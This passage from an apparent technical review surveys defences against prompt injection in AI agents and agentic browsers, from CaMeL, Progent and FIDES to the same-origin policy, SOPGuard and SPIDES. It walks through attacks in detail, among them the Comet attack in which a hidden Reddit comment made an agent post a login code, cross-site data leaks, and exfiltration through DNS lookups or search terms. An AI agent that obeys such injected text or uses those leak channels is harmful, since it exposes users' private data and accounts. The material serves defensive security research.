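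Willison allows one exception to the rule that the reader's output must not reach the planner. If the reader has to pick from a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. An answer that passes this check can't contain a new instruction, though the reader may still choose the wrong category.

He also calls his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a developer who accidentally passes the reader's text to the planner undoes the protection. The controller also has to show the user some of the reader's output. A hostile email could make the reader write a summary that tells the user to copy scrambled text containing private data into a website.

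### Six designs and what each leaves open

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not expect any general-purpose agent built on current language models to be reliably safe. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, so that after an agent has read untrusted text, the text cannot trigger a consequential action. Their catalogue has six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
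|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
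| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only as variables | Change the contents of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, which can call the reader | Change the values the program works with |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action, but not the wording of the reply |

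The map-reduce pattern limits what an attacker can do by restricting the answers a model can give about each file. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who hides instructions in a file can get that file sent to the accounts department, but can't make the agent send anything else. The attacker could have done the same by submitting a fake invoice.

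CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known example of the code pattern. The planner writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may receive it, and checks the labels before a tool call. Narisetty and colleagues report that on AgentDojo it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection covered by its threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used almost three times as much text as the undefended agent.

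### Rules for each tool call

Another approach lets the model read freely and plan as it goes, but restricts the tool calls it can make. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a system that checks every call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on arguments such as a message's recipient. If no rule allows a call, Progent blocks it.

In their main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email headed "TODOs for the week". It proceeds as follows:

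1. A language model writes the first rule from the user's request alone. The rule allows a search for that email and nothing else.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.
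4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

At the second step, an email led to new permissions that the task needed. An attacker would like the injected email to do the same at the fourth. Progent therefore treats adding permissions differently from removing them. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

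A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules must not allow any call that the old ones would have blocked. A solver, which is a program that proves logical statements, checks this without reading the email, so the email's wording cannot influence the result. Any update that fails this check needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates did.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. In these tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every added permission automatically, to represent a careless user, so the guarantee about new permissions didn't apply. The low rates therefore depended partly on the attacks not fooling the model that wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

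Progent is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a seller tricking a shopping agent into choosing the seller's product.

### An adaptive test of Progent

These benchmarks used fixed attacks, and good results against fixed attacks had been a poor guide to the security of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. An attacker who knows how Progent works might target the model that writes its rules. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness because that model reads whatever the tools return.

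Shi and colleagues had tried such attacks themselves, and in June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe repeated the exercise independently. They wrote an injection that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised part of the task, in the hope that the rule-writing model would permit it. Both the agent and the rule-writer were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers ran the whole test three times and averaged the attack success rates:

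| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better against Progent than the standard one, but this may be mostly because the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. They tried one handwritten template and did not search automatically for better ones. They also didn't test an attack that used only tools the rules already allowed, which they name as the next experiment. The third setting provides no evidence because the small model did not follow the injections even without a defence. LaunchSafe builds security tools on the same principle, so it has an interest in the result,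 although the researchers describe these limits openly.

Task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, so a likely reason for the drop is that the small model wrote poor rules.

### Tasks that change along the way

A programmer writing a login page knows every query the page will need, but an agent often doesn't know its next step until it has read something. Some tasks cannot be planned in advance at all. For example, a shop's checkout page may require a login, which may in turn require a code that the shop emails to the customer. Even without an attacker, a missing software package can make the original plan useless, as Xiang and colleagues note.

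AgentDojo hardly tests this, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore designed all 60 tasks in AgentDyn to require a change of plan. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as the request to log in, so an agent that ignores every instruction it reads will fail.

With no defence, the four main models tested completed between 10% and 60% of the tasks. With Progent they completed between 3% and 25%, and with CaMeL they completed none. CaMeL also allowed no attacks to succeed, but an agent that does nothing would achieve the same. Progent's rules failed in a different way. The agent had more than 30 tools, and over a long task the rule-writing model's mistakes accumulated until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool.

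DRIFT, which starts with a plan but lets a model approve changes to it, did better, at 12% to 37%. Three of AgentDyn's authors also built DRIFT and may have designed the benchmark with its strengths in mind, though *DRIFT* (2025) acknowledges that every defence it compared did poorly there. Meta-SecAlign, which relies on training, completed 55% of the tasks and let 9% of attacks succeed. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and Meta-SecAlign had failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive ones.

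CaMeL scored zero on tasks that Li and colleagues chose because a fixed plan would not suffice, so the score doesn't predict how it would do on a typical day's work. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out one way of getting past an unexpected step. Still, given a mixture of tasks, such an agent would fail at many of the longer ones.

A fixed plan can handle more situations if it includes alternatives. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before anything appears on the screen, the planner writes a program with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that ran without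 the restriction.

### False values in a correct plan

A fixed plan protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. Suppose an attacker takes over Bob's account and writes, "Please send me the payroll file." The reader correctly reports that the email requests the payroll file, the controller finds it, and the agent sends it to Bob's address, where the attacker can read it. The agent has followed the planner's four steps exactly. If the plan had taken the address from the email instead of the address book, the attacker could also have chosen where the file went.

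Parameterised queries have the same limit. A bank's website can insert an account number into a payment query safely, but the bank will still pay whichever account the number belongs to. This is usually acceptable because the customer typed the number and has the right to spend the money. With an agent, a stranger may have supplied the number. *SPA* (2026) describes a plan that runs as the user intended but pays a bank account the attacker chose, without any malicious instruction. *PlanGuard* (2026), which compares an agent's actions with a plan made from the user's request alone, has the same problem with the request "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can confirm that paying is the right action, but it has nothing to check the amount or the account against.

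Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, measured how often false values get through. In their attacks, a stranger's text imitates information that the agent would normally trust, such as the name of an email's sender. They ran 108 of these attacks on AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent's model:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
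|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Plan, then execute (a system called IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Dual model (CaMeL without its checks on labels) | 25.0% |
| Rules for each call (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with its strictest checks on labels | 0% |

Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same undefended agent. A separate model checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, but it let 94 of the 108 attacks through because the actions did match.

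Fixing the steps helped least. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner helped more, but the reader could still extract a false value, which the plan then used. Progent stopped an attack when its rules happened to restrict the value the attacker had changed. A rule can do this if the right value is known in advance, as Bob's address is, but not if the agent has to find it in the email. Only CaMeL's strictest setting, which tracks where every value came from, stopped all the attacks, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

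## Walls between websites, and agents that carry data across them

CaMeL has to build its own record of where each value came from. Browsers have kept a simpler record since the 1990s. They track which website each page came from and use this to stop one site's scripts from reading another site's pages. But engineers designed this rule for scripts, and an agent working inside the browser can carry data from one site to another despite it.

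### A bank tab and a hostile tab

Suppose a user logs in to a bank in one browser tab and opens a hostile website in another. The browser holds the session cookie that identifies the user to the bank. If a script on the hostile page could use the browser to request the user's bank statement and read the reply, it could send the statement to the attacker.

The same-origin policy prevents this. It relies on the same origins (scheme, host name and port) that browsers check in a passkey login. When a script on page A tries to read data belonging to page B, the browser allows it only if

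(scheme, host, port) of A = (scheme, host, port) of B

Suppose the statement is at www.bank.example and the browser loaded it over https on the standard port, 443. The comparison then gives these results:

| Page running the script | Scheme | Host name | Port | Can it read the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's help page | https | www.bank.example | 443 | Yes |
| An unencrypted version of the bank's site | http | www.bank.example | 80 | No |
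| The bank's blog | https | blog.bank.example | 443 | No |
| A test server on the same host | https | www.bank.example | 8443 | No |
| The hostile page | https | hostile.example | 443 | No |

*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) explains that an origin includes the scheme because an attacker who controls the network can alter an unencrypted page, and could otherwise use it to read the encrypted one.

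The policy restricts reading much more than sending. A page can show images and run scripts from any site, and can display another site's page inside itself in a frame. It can also send data to other sites, and a browser that blocked this couldn't follow links. But the page's scripts generally can't read what other sites send back unless those sites have opted in.

The policy meets all three parts of the test for a structural fix when the scripts come from a hostile page. The browser makes the decision, it takes the origin from the address it loaded, and it offers the user no button to let the hostile page in. The policy does not help if an attacker gets a script into the bank's page through cross-site scripting, because that script has the bank's origin.

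### From Netscape to a written standard

The policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. That year Netscape released a test version of Navigator 2, the first browser to run JavaScript. The definition of an origin became an internet standard only in 2011, in Barth's RFC 6454. By then the policy had "evolved largely organically", and older features such as cookies still followed slightly different boundaries. Some early browsers had tried taint tracking, which follows sensitive data as it moves through a program, but their developers found it too difficult to implement.

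Engineers have since repaired two weaknesses. One allowed an attack called cross-site request forgery. Because pages can send data anywhere, a hostile page could submit a transfer form to the bank, and the browser would attach the user's cookie. The hostile page could not read the reply, but the bank would still transfer the money. One defence is for the browser to add a header identifying the origin that caused the request, so that the bank can refuse transfers that did not start on its own pages.

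The other weakness was in the browser. Early browsers ran every page in a single process, so a hostile page that exploited a programming flaw might reach the memory holding the bank's page. Browsers later gave each tab its own process, and then used separate processes for different sites even within one tab, which Chrome calls site isolation.

### An agent that copies between tabs

The same-origin policy has never applied to people. A user can copy an account number from their bank's page and paste it into a public forum, and the browser will not block this, because the user chose to do it.

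An agentic browser has a built-in language agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. The agent is not a script on either page, so the policy does not restrict it. Text from the bank's page can stay in the agent's history when it moves on to the forum. A forum post might contain an injected instruction to include the account number in a reply. If the model follows it, the agent types the number into the reply box, and the browser handles this like any other typing.

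In August 2025 the browser maker Brave published a demonstration of such an attack on Comet, a rival browser made by the AI company Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a Reddit page with instructions hidden in a comment. When the user clicked a button to summarise the page, the agent found the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. With these, the attacker could take over the Perplexity account. Perplexity made a first fix within two days of Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete. Brave's later tests suggested that the problem was solved, but after publishing, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully fixed it.

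Other agentic browsers had similar weaknesses. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven in early 2026 for their paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. In four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet), the agent read frames from a different site than the page around them. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge ignored frames but freely read other tabs. In Atlas, the researchers transferred stolen data both from a frame to the page around it and from the page to a frame. Theft by a frame is more worrying because frames often contain advertisements.

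Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple attempts at injection failed on the other three browsers that read frames, because the models refused to follow instructions in web content. OpenAI declined their report about Atlas, saying it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The researchers had deliberately not tried to write a sophisticated injection. They argue that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection, and they recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

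### How often agents leak data between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with SOPBench, a benchmark published in June. In each test, the user first asks the agent to do something on a page with private information, such as a bank, an airline account or a pharmacy. The user then gives it an ordinary task on a page where other people can see or collect what it writes, such as replying to a Reddit post or filling in a Google form. The second page contains an injected instruction to include a particular detail from the private page. The benchmark combines ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination, and nearly all the pages are synthetic.

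The researchers tested five agentic browsers. Three were open source, and on these they could run each of the 50 combinations 100 times. They had to operate the other two, Comet and Atlas, by hand, so they ran each combination only three times. Three runs are far too few to judge any single combination, but the runs are informative together. Atlas leaked the requested detail in 99 of 150 runs (66%). If the runs were independent, its true rate on this benchmark is probably between 58% and 73%. Comet leaked the detail in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which of three models it used.

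Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms but 12 of 30 on GitHub. A likely reason is that forms are meant to collect information, so the injected request looked like part of the task.

The model in Atlas was GPT-5.5, which had resisted attack in nearly 90% of the adaptive tests on AgentDojo. The two tests differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that a model's resistance on one set of tasks does not reliably predict its resistance on another. The injections against Atlas and Comet were handwritten. When the researchers used an automated search to improve the wording against BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers, its average leak rate on Reddit pages rose from 20% to 54% with GPT-5.4.

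Without an injection, BrowserOS leaked nothing when it visited the two pages one after the other. But it leaked every time the private page was in a frame on the destination page and the user asked it to write a summary of the whole page in a text box there. This leak is less alarming because the user had asked for everything on the page, and because most sites with private information prevent other sites from displaying them in frames.

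### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin as a label.
2. When the model produces new text, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The new text receives the labels of all those items.
3. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard looks up the labels of the text.
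4. If any label differs from the page's own origin, SOPGuard pauses and shows the user a box naming the sites involved, with buttons to approve or deny.

If the model made a text x from the stored items in a set J, the labels of x are

O(x) = the union of O(j) for every item j in J

and the agent can write x to a page with origin k without asking only if O(x) contains no origin other than k.

With SOPGuard, BrowserOS had no violations on the benchmark. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer on average, and success rates on three sets of ordinary web tasks changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. However, the absence of violations depends on users refusing the transfers that SOPGuard prompts them to review. A user who often approves legitimate transfers may approve a harmful one out of habit.

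Step 2 is also a weakness because the model works out the labels itself, possibly while reading an injection. In step 1 the browser supplies them, and an attacker cannot forge them. The researchers wrote injections designed to make the model label the private text as coming from the current page. Handwritten ones hardly ever helped the attacker, and an automated search raised the violation rate only slightly. One reason is that SOPGuard can match text copied word for word to a stored item without relying on the model. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may be possible. SOPGuard is not a full structural fix, because an attacker might manipulate either the model or the user.

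*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) proposes a deterministic rule, so an attacker has nobody to persuade. The browser lists the origin of every page and file that the agent has loaded in the current chat. If the list is empty, the agent can make requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent can make requests only to that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent can make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. The rule would prevent an agent that had read a recipe on one site from ordering the ingredients on another. Wang and colleagues rejected a similar idea, labelling every text with every origin in the agent's history, because it would cause too many false alarms.

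### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Parker describes Agent Origin Sets, a Google design that limits each task to the websites it needs. Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent can read pages from the read-only origins, and it can also click and type on the read-writable ones. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't send that frame to the model.

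Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, so the agent gets read-only access to the recipe site and read-write access to a supermarket's site. An injection on the recipe page could still make the agent buy the wrong things, but it could not make the agent open the user's mail or post on a forum.

An attacker would therefore want to add a site to the lists. The planning model can propose one, but only a separate gating function can add it, after judging whether the site is relevant to the task. The gating function does not read web content, so injected text cannot reach it directly. When the agent tries to visit a new page, Chrome checks the request with a variant of the model that reviews the agent's other actions. Relevance is still a matter of judgment, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google has not made clear how Chrome determines it or how well the decision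 would withstand malicious input.

The first version, in December 2025, tracked only the read-writable origins. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later that Chrome's agent read frames from other sites. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but gave no error rate for the gate.

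Origin sets also do not control what data moves between the listed sites. If a task needs both the user's bank and a public forum, the agent can read the bank's page and write on the forum, as in the SOPBench attacks.

### Filtering requests with CELLMATE

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) proposes limiting what an agent can do on each site as well as which sites it can use. Rules about clicks would not work well, because a click at the same place on the screen might open an email or delete it. Rules about navigation are easy to get around. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to a site, it used a search engine and clicked on the result.

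CELLMATE instead checks HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website's server. Whatever the agent clicks, an order or a deletion normally reaches the server as such a request. The system works as follows:

1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists its important requests and what they do, such as placing an order.
2. The website or another trusted party writes rules for these actions, for instance to allow orders up to a set amount.
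3. A language model selects the rules that the task needs. It reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the rules, and it fills in details such as a limit of $50. The user then confirms the selection.
4. A browser extension checks every request and blocks those that the rules do not allow.

A rule can also count requests, which prevents the agent from getting around a $50 limit by placing two orders for $49.

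Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab, a site for managing software projects, to simulate an agent completely under an attacker's control. The user's task required only reading and responding to an issue, but the scripts tried actions such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Every attack needed an action that the rules did not allow, so the test confirms that CELLMATE enforces its rules but not that the rules would stop every attack. For example, an agent allowed to comment could still put private data in a comment.

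The slowdown was modest, with pages taking 7.25% to 15% longer to load. In a separate test, each of three models chose exactly the right rules for at least 94% of tasks. The larger obstacle is that websites would have to publish and maintain the sitemaps, a burden that Roesner and Kohlbrenner also criticise.

### Leaks through images and links

An agent can also leak data by putting it in the address of an image or link that points to the attacker's server. Images are especially useful to attackers because browsers load them automatically, while a link in the agent's answer sends nothing until the user or the agent opens it. The same-origin policy permits both kinds of request.

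A list of approved sites does not necessarily close this channel. Trail of Bits got around such restrictions in agentic browsers it did not name. In one case, the agent put the stolen word in front of an approved site's domain name. The resulting address did not exist, but the browser had to look it up, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups on the network could read the word. In another, the agent searched Google for the stolen data along with rare words, and the attacker could find the search in the statistics Google gives website owners.

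Chrome blocks the simplest form of the leak with a deterministic check that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. An address newly made from a user's private data should not be among them. Anthropic's restriction on its page-fetching tool and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode also limit where requests can go.

An agent's choice between public addresses can still reveal information. If the 26 pages, one for each letter, that Ayush Paul used against Claude had been publicly known, a check on each address alone would have allowed every visit, and each visit would still have revealed a letter.

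### Whether the origin is the right unit

Many jobs people want to give a browser agent consist of moving data between sites. Parker's example is collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping basket on another. Berschadski suggests copying details from public professional profiles into a company's recruitment system, and collecting invoices from several suppliers' websites. A strict barrier between origins would make these jobs impossible, and confirming each transfer would be tedious.

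A barrier between origins also doesn't stop leaks within a single site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent collected the names of contacts and parts of other messages. The agent could leak these through Instagram's own chat if it had a tool for using the page. The private messages and the attacker's message have the same origin, so SOPGuard's comparison would not detect the leak. Any site that shows users content from strangers has this problem, including Slack, GitHub and Reddit.

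The mismatch existed before agents. Barth gives the example of a university that hosts all its students' web pages under one host name. The pages share an origin, although the students have no reason to trust one another. He calls the size of the unit "a historical artifact" of how the policy developed.

Many sites load scripts from advertisers and other companies, and the browser treats whatever those scripts add to the page as the site's own. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) examined 1,270 real web pages and found that browsers attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Chrome's agent would therefore read an advertisement that a script had written directly into the page, even though Chrome hides frames that belong to unrelated origins.

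Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element of a page. It then gives the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement cannot influence what the agent does with the checkout button. The harness allows only actions that the element supports, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. In tests on 1,091 pages with injected attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning model, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary one. The attacks that got past INTACT's model could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The restriction disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks. But INTACT treats everything the site's own server sends as trusted, which on Instagram would include the malicious message.

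Barth warns against dividing an origin into smaller units inside an ordinary browser, because scripts on one part of a site can usually reach the rest. A harness has more freedom to make such divisions because it controls what the agent reads and does. With a suitable sitemap, CELLMATE could let an agent post comments on a site but not open private messages there. When a task requires both, CELLMATE does not check whether text from a message ends up in a comment.

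## Labels that follow data to the point of action

The harness has to follow data through the agent's work to find out whether text from a private message ends up in a public comment. In information-flow control, each piece of data carries a label, everything derived from it inherits the label, and the harness checks the labels before an action takes effect. CaMeL uses this method, which is about fifty years old.

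### Secrecy and integrity labels in the 1970s

Computers in the 1970s could control who opened a file, but most did not control where its contents went afterwards, so a user with permission to read a secret file could copy it into a public one. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed giving every file, program variable and user a security class, and setting a rule for when information may flow from one class to another. Anything computed from two items gets a class at least as strict as both. For example, a result computed from a medical record and a financial record could go only to places cleared for both.

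Denning's classes protect secrets. A year later, K. J. Biba used similar labels to keep bad data from corrupting trusted programs. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Biba wrote for the US Air Force, compares several policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program's integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and the program can then no longer change anything above that level. Biba noted that this has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program can lose the ability to change its own work by reading one file, and the only remedy is to restart it. The strict integrity policy avoids this by forbidding a program to read data less trustworthy than itself, but the program then can't use a lot of data.

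Designers of language agents have the same choice. A session flag that changes from "clean" to "exposed" when the agent reads a web page implements the low-water-mark policy, while a planner that never reads untrusted text follows the strict policy.

### How two labels combine

For agents, a label usually has two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the other part is the set of people or websites permitted to read the data. If the agent derives something from an item with integrity I₁ and permitted readers R₁ and another with I₂ and R₂, the label of the result is

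(the lower of I₁ and I₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The result is untrusted if either item is, and only those who may read both items may read it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work for a company whose budget file all three may read. Only staff can edit the file, so it is trusted. Dev, an outside supplier, emails a quote to Ben and Carla. Dev wrote the email, so it is untrusted, and its permitted readers are Ben, Carla and Dev. Ben's agent then writes a note comparing the quote with the budget:

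- integrity: trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted;
- readers: {Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Dev is not allowed to read the note because it could reveal the budget, and Ana is not allowed to because she did not receive the quote. Ben would probably be happy for Ana to have it, so the rule is sometimes stricter than anyone wants.

### The two policies

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out two policies that use these labels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from the same group at Microsoft, call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

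- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision to take it or the details that matter, such as the recipient of a payment.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to recipients who are all permitted to read it.

For an action that does nothing except send data, it is enough to satisfy either policy. If no untrusted text influenced the decision, no attacker caused it, and the harness can assume that the user wanted the data to go there. If every recipient may read the data, an attacker who did cause the sending has not exposed a secret. Ben's agent gives three cases:

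| What the agent tries to send | Untrusted influence? | May the recipient read it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget to Dev, at Ben's request, before reading any email | No | No | Allowed |
| The note to Carla, after reading Dev's email | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| The note to Dev, after reading Dev's email | Yes | No | Blocked, or referred to Ben |

Permitted flow is not enough for a payment or a deletion, because either can do harm without revealing anything. It can also be too weak for some messages. Dev's email might lead the agent to send Carla a false account number, and Carla may act on it because it came from Ben. A designer worried about this can require both policies for messages, but then the agent could not send Carla the note without Ben's approval.

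Neither policy protects against the model's own mistakes. An agent that has read only trusted text can still misunderstand Ben and send the budget to the wrong person, and the trusted-action policy would allow it.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built these policies into a system called FIDES. Its harness labels the planner's context by combining the labels of everything the planner has read. If the planner read every email and web page it fetched, its context would soon become untrusted, and the agent, much like Biba's program, would lose the ability to take consequential actions.

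FIDES therefore borrows variables from the dual-model pattern, and it calls that pattern's reader the quarantined model. But FIDES hides a piece of data only if reading it would make the context's label stricter. In a list of emails, the planner might read the dates and sender addresses directly and see variable names instead of the subjects and bodies.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the three latest emails, sent to a colleague named Maria:

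1. The planner fetches the emails. The harness stores the untrusted parts in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The harness stores the summary in a second variable, which inherits the untrusted label.
3. The planner sends the second variable to Maria. The policy for this tool requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but lets the body be untrusted, so the harness allows the call.

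An injection in one of the emails could spoil the summary, but it could not change who receives it.

Other tasks require the planner to read a variable's contents. If the user asks the agent to complete the tasks on an emailed to-do list, the planner must read the list to choose its next step. FIDES lets it inspect the variable, but doing so makes the context untrusted, and from then on the harness refuses any call that requires a trusted decision. The harness would therefore block a money transfer even if an injection in the list caused the planner to request one.

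As a compromise, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and see only the yes or no. The label records that the answer is a single bit (one of two values), and a policy may permit the agent to create a calendar event on that basis. Costa and colleagues consider a yes or no unlikely to carry a prompt injection. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, reply that one bit can be enough to make the planner take a harmful branch. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a supplier once an email confirms delivery, a dishonest supplier can trigger the payment with an email that gets the quarantined model to answer "yes".

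### FIDES on AgentDojo

Without any defence, 152 injections succeeded against an agent using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. With hidden variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still read a variable containing an injection and follow it. With the checks, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and concluded that the attacker had not achieved anything the policies were meant to prevent.

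Zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The labels were therefore certain to cover every attack, and the test mainly confirms that the checks work when the labels are right. It says more about the cost in usefulness, which the researchers measured without attacks:

| AgentDojo setting | Tasks completed with no checks | With checks but no hidden variables | With FIDES |
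|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data restored some of the task completion lost to the checks, except in the travel setting. Many travel tools were safe to use after reading untrusted text, so there was little to restore, and GPT-4o often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

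The planner in FIDES has no information about the policies, so it sometimes inspects a variable unnecessarily and blocks its own next step. Kolluri and colleagues described the policies and labels to the planner and required it to give a reason before each inspection. With o3-mini, the modified planner completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

### Masking parts of a web page

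FIDES relies on tools that return data in separate fields and have known effects. A browser agent gets a whole page at once, and a shop's page may mix the shop's own text with a stranger's review and the user's card number. The agent's tools, such as clicking, also have no single known effect.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem. Under its method, UCM, a website's owner marks the parts of each page they cannot vouch for, such as reviews and advertisements. The harness replaces those parts with placeholders like "user comment" before the page reaches the agent. If the agent needs information from a comment, it queries a quarantined model that can return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. On ten websites built for the test, agents completed about as many tasks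 as without the defence, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

A restricted answer can still be false, and UCM does not record that it came from a stranger. UCM also does not restrict where the agent may send private data.

### SPIDES

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, address both gaps by applying the two policies to every browser action. The system, which they published in October 2026, works as follows:

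1. The user keeps a list of websites whose operators they trust.
2. The operators of those sites add labels to the page's code, giving the integrity and permitted readers of each element. An element without a label takes that of the element around it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.
3. When the agent opens a page, the harness replaces text with a variable name if reading it would make the context's label stricter. The agent can pass the variable to a quarantined model or inspect it, as in FIDES.
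4. Before each action, the harness checks the labels of the agent's context and of any data in the action against the policy for that kind of action.
5. If the action fails the check, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

The harness cannot predict what a click will do, so it assumes the worst that the site would allow:

| Browser action | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | Nothing |
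| Clicking, submitting a form or opening an address on a trusted site | Trusted action |
| The same on any other site | Either policy |
| Filling in a form without submitting it, on any site | Either policy |
| Running code in the page | Always blocked |

The rule is stricter for trusted sites because the user may be logged in there, and a click might buy something or delete an account. SPIDES assumes the user has no accounts on other sites, so a click there could leak data but wouldn't carry the user's authority.

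Suppose the agent is on a trusted shop's page that contains the price of a pair of earbuds, a review telling the agent to email a stranger, and the last digits of the user's saved card. The agent receives the price in full and a variable name for each of the other two. If the user simply asked it to buy the earbuds, it can do so without reading the review, and every click is allowed. If the user asked it to buy them only if the latest review is good, it has to inspect something derived from the review. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the click on "Buy" needs the user's approval.

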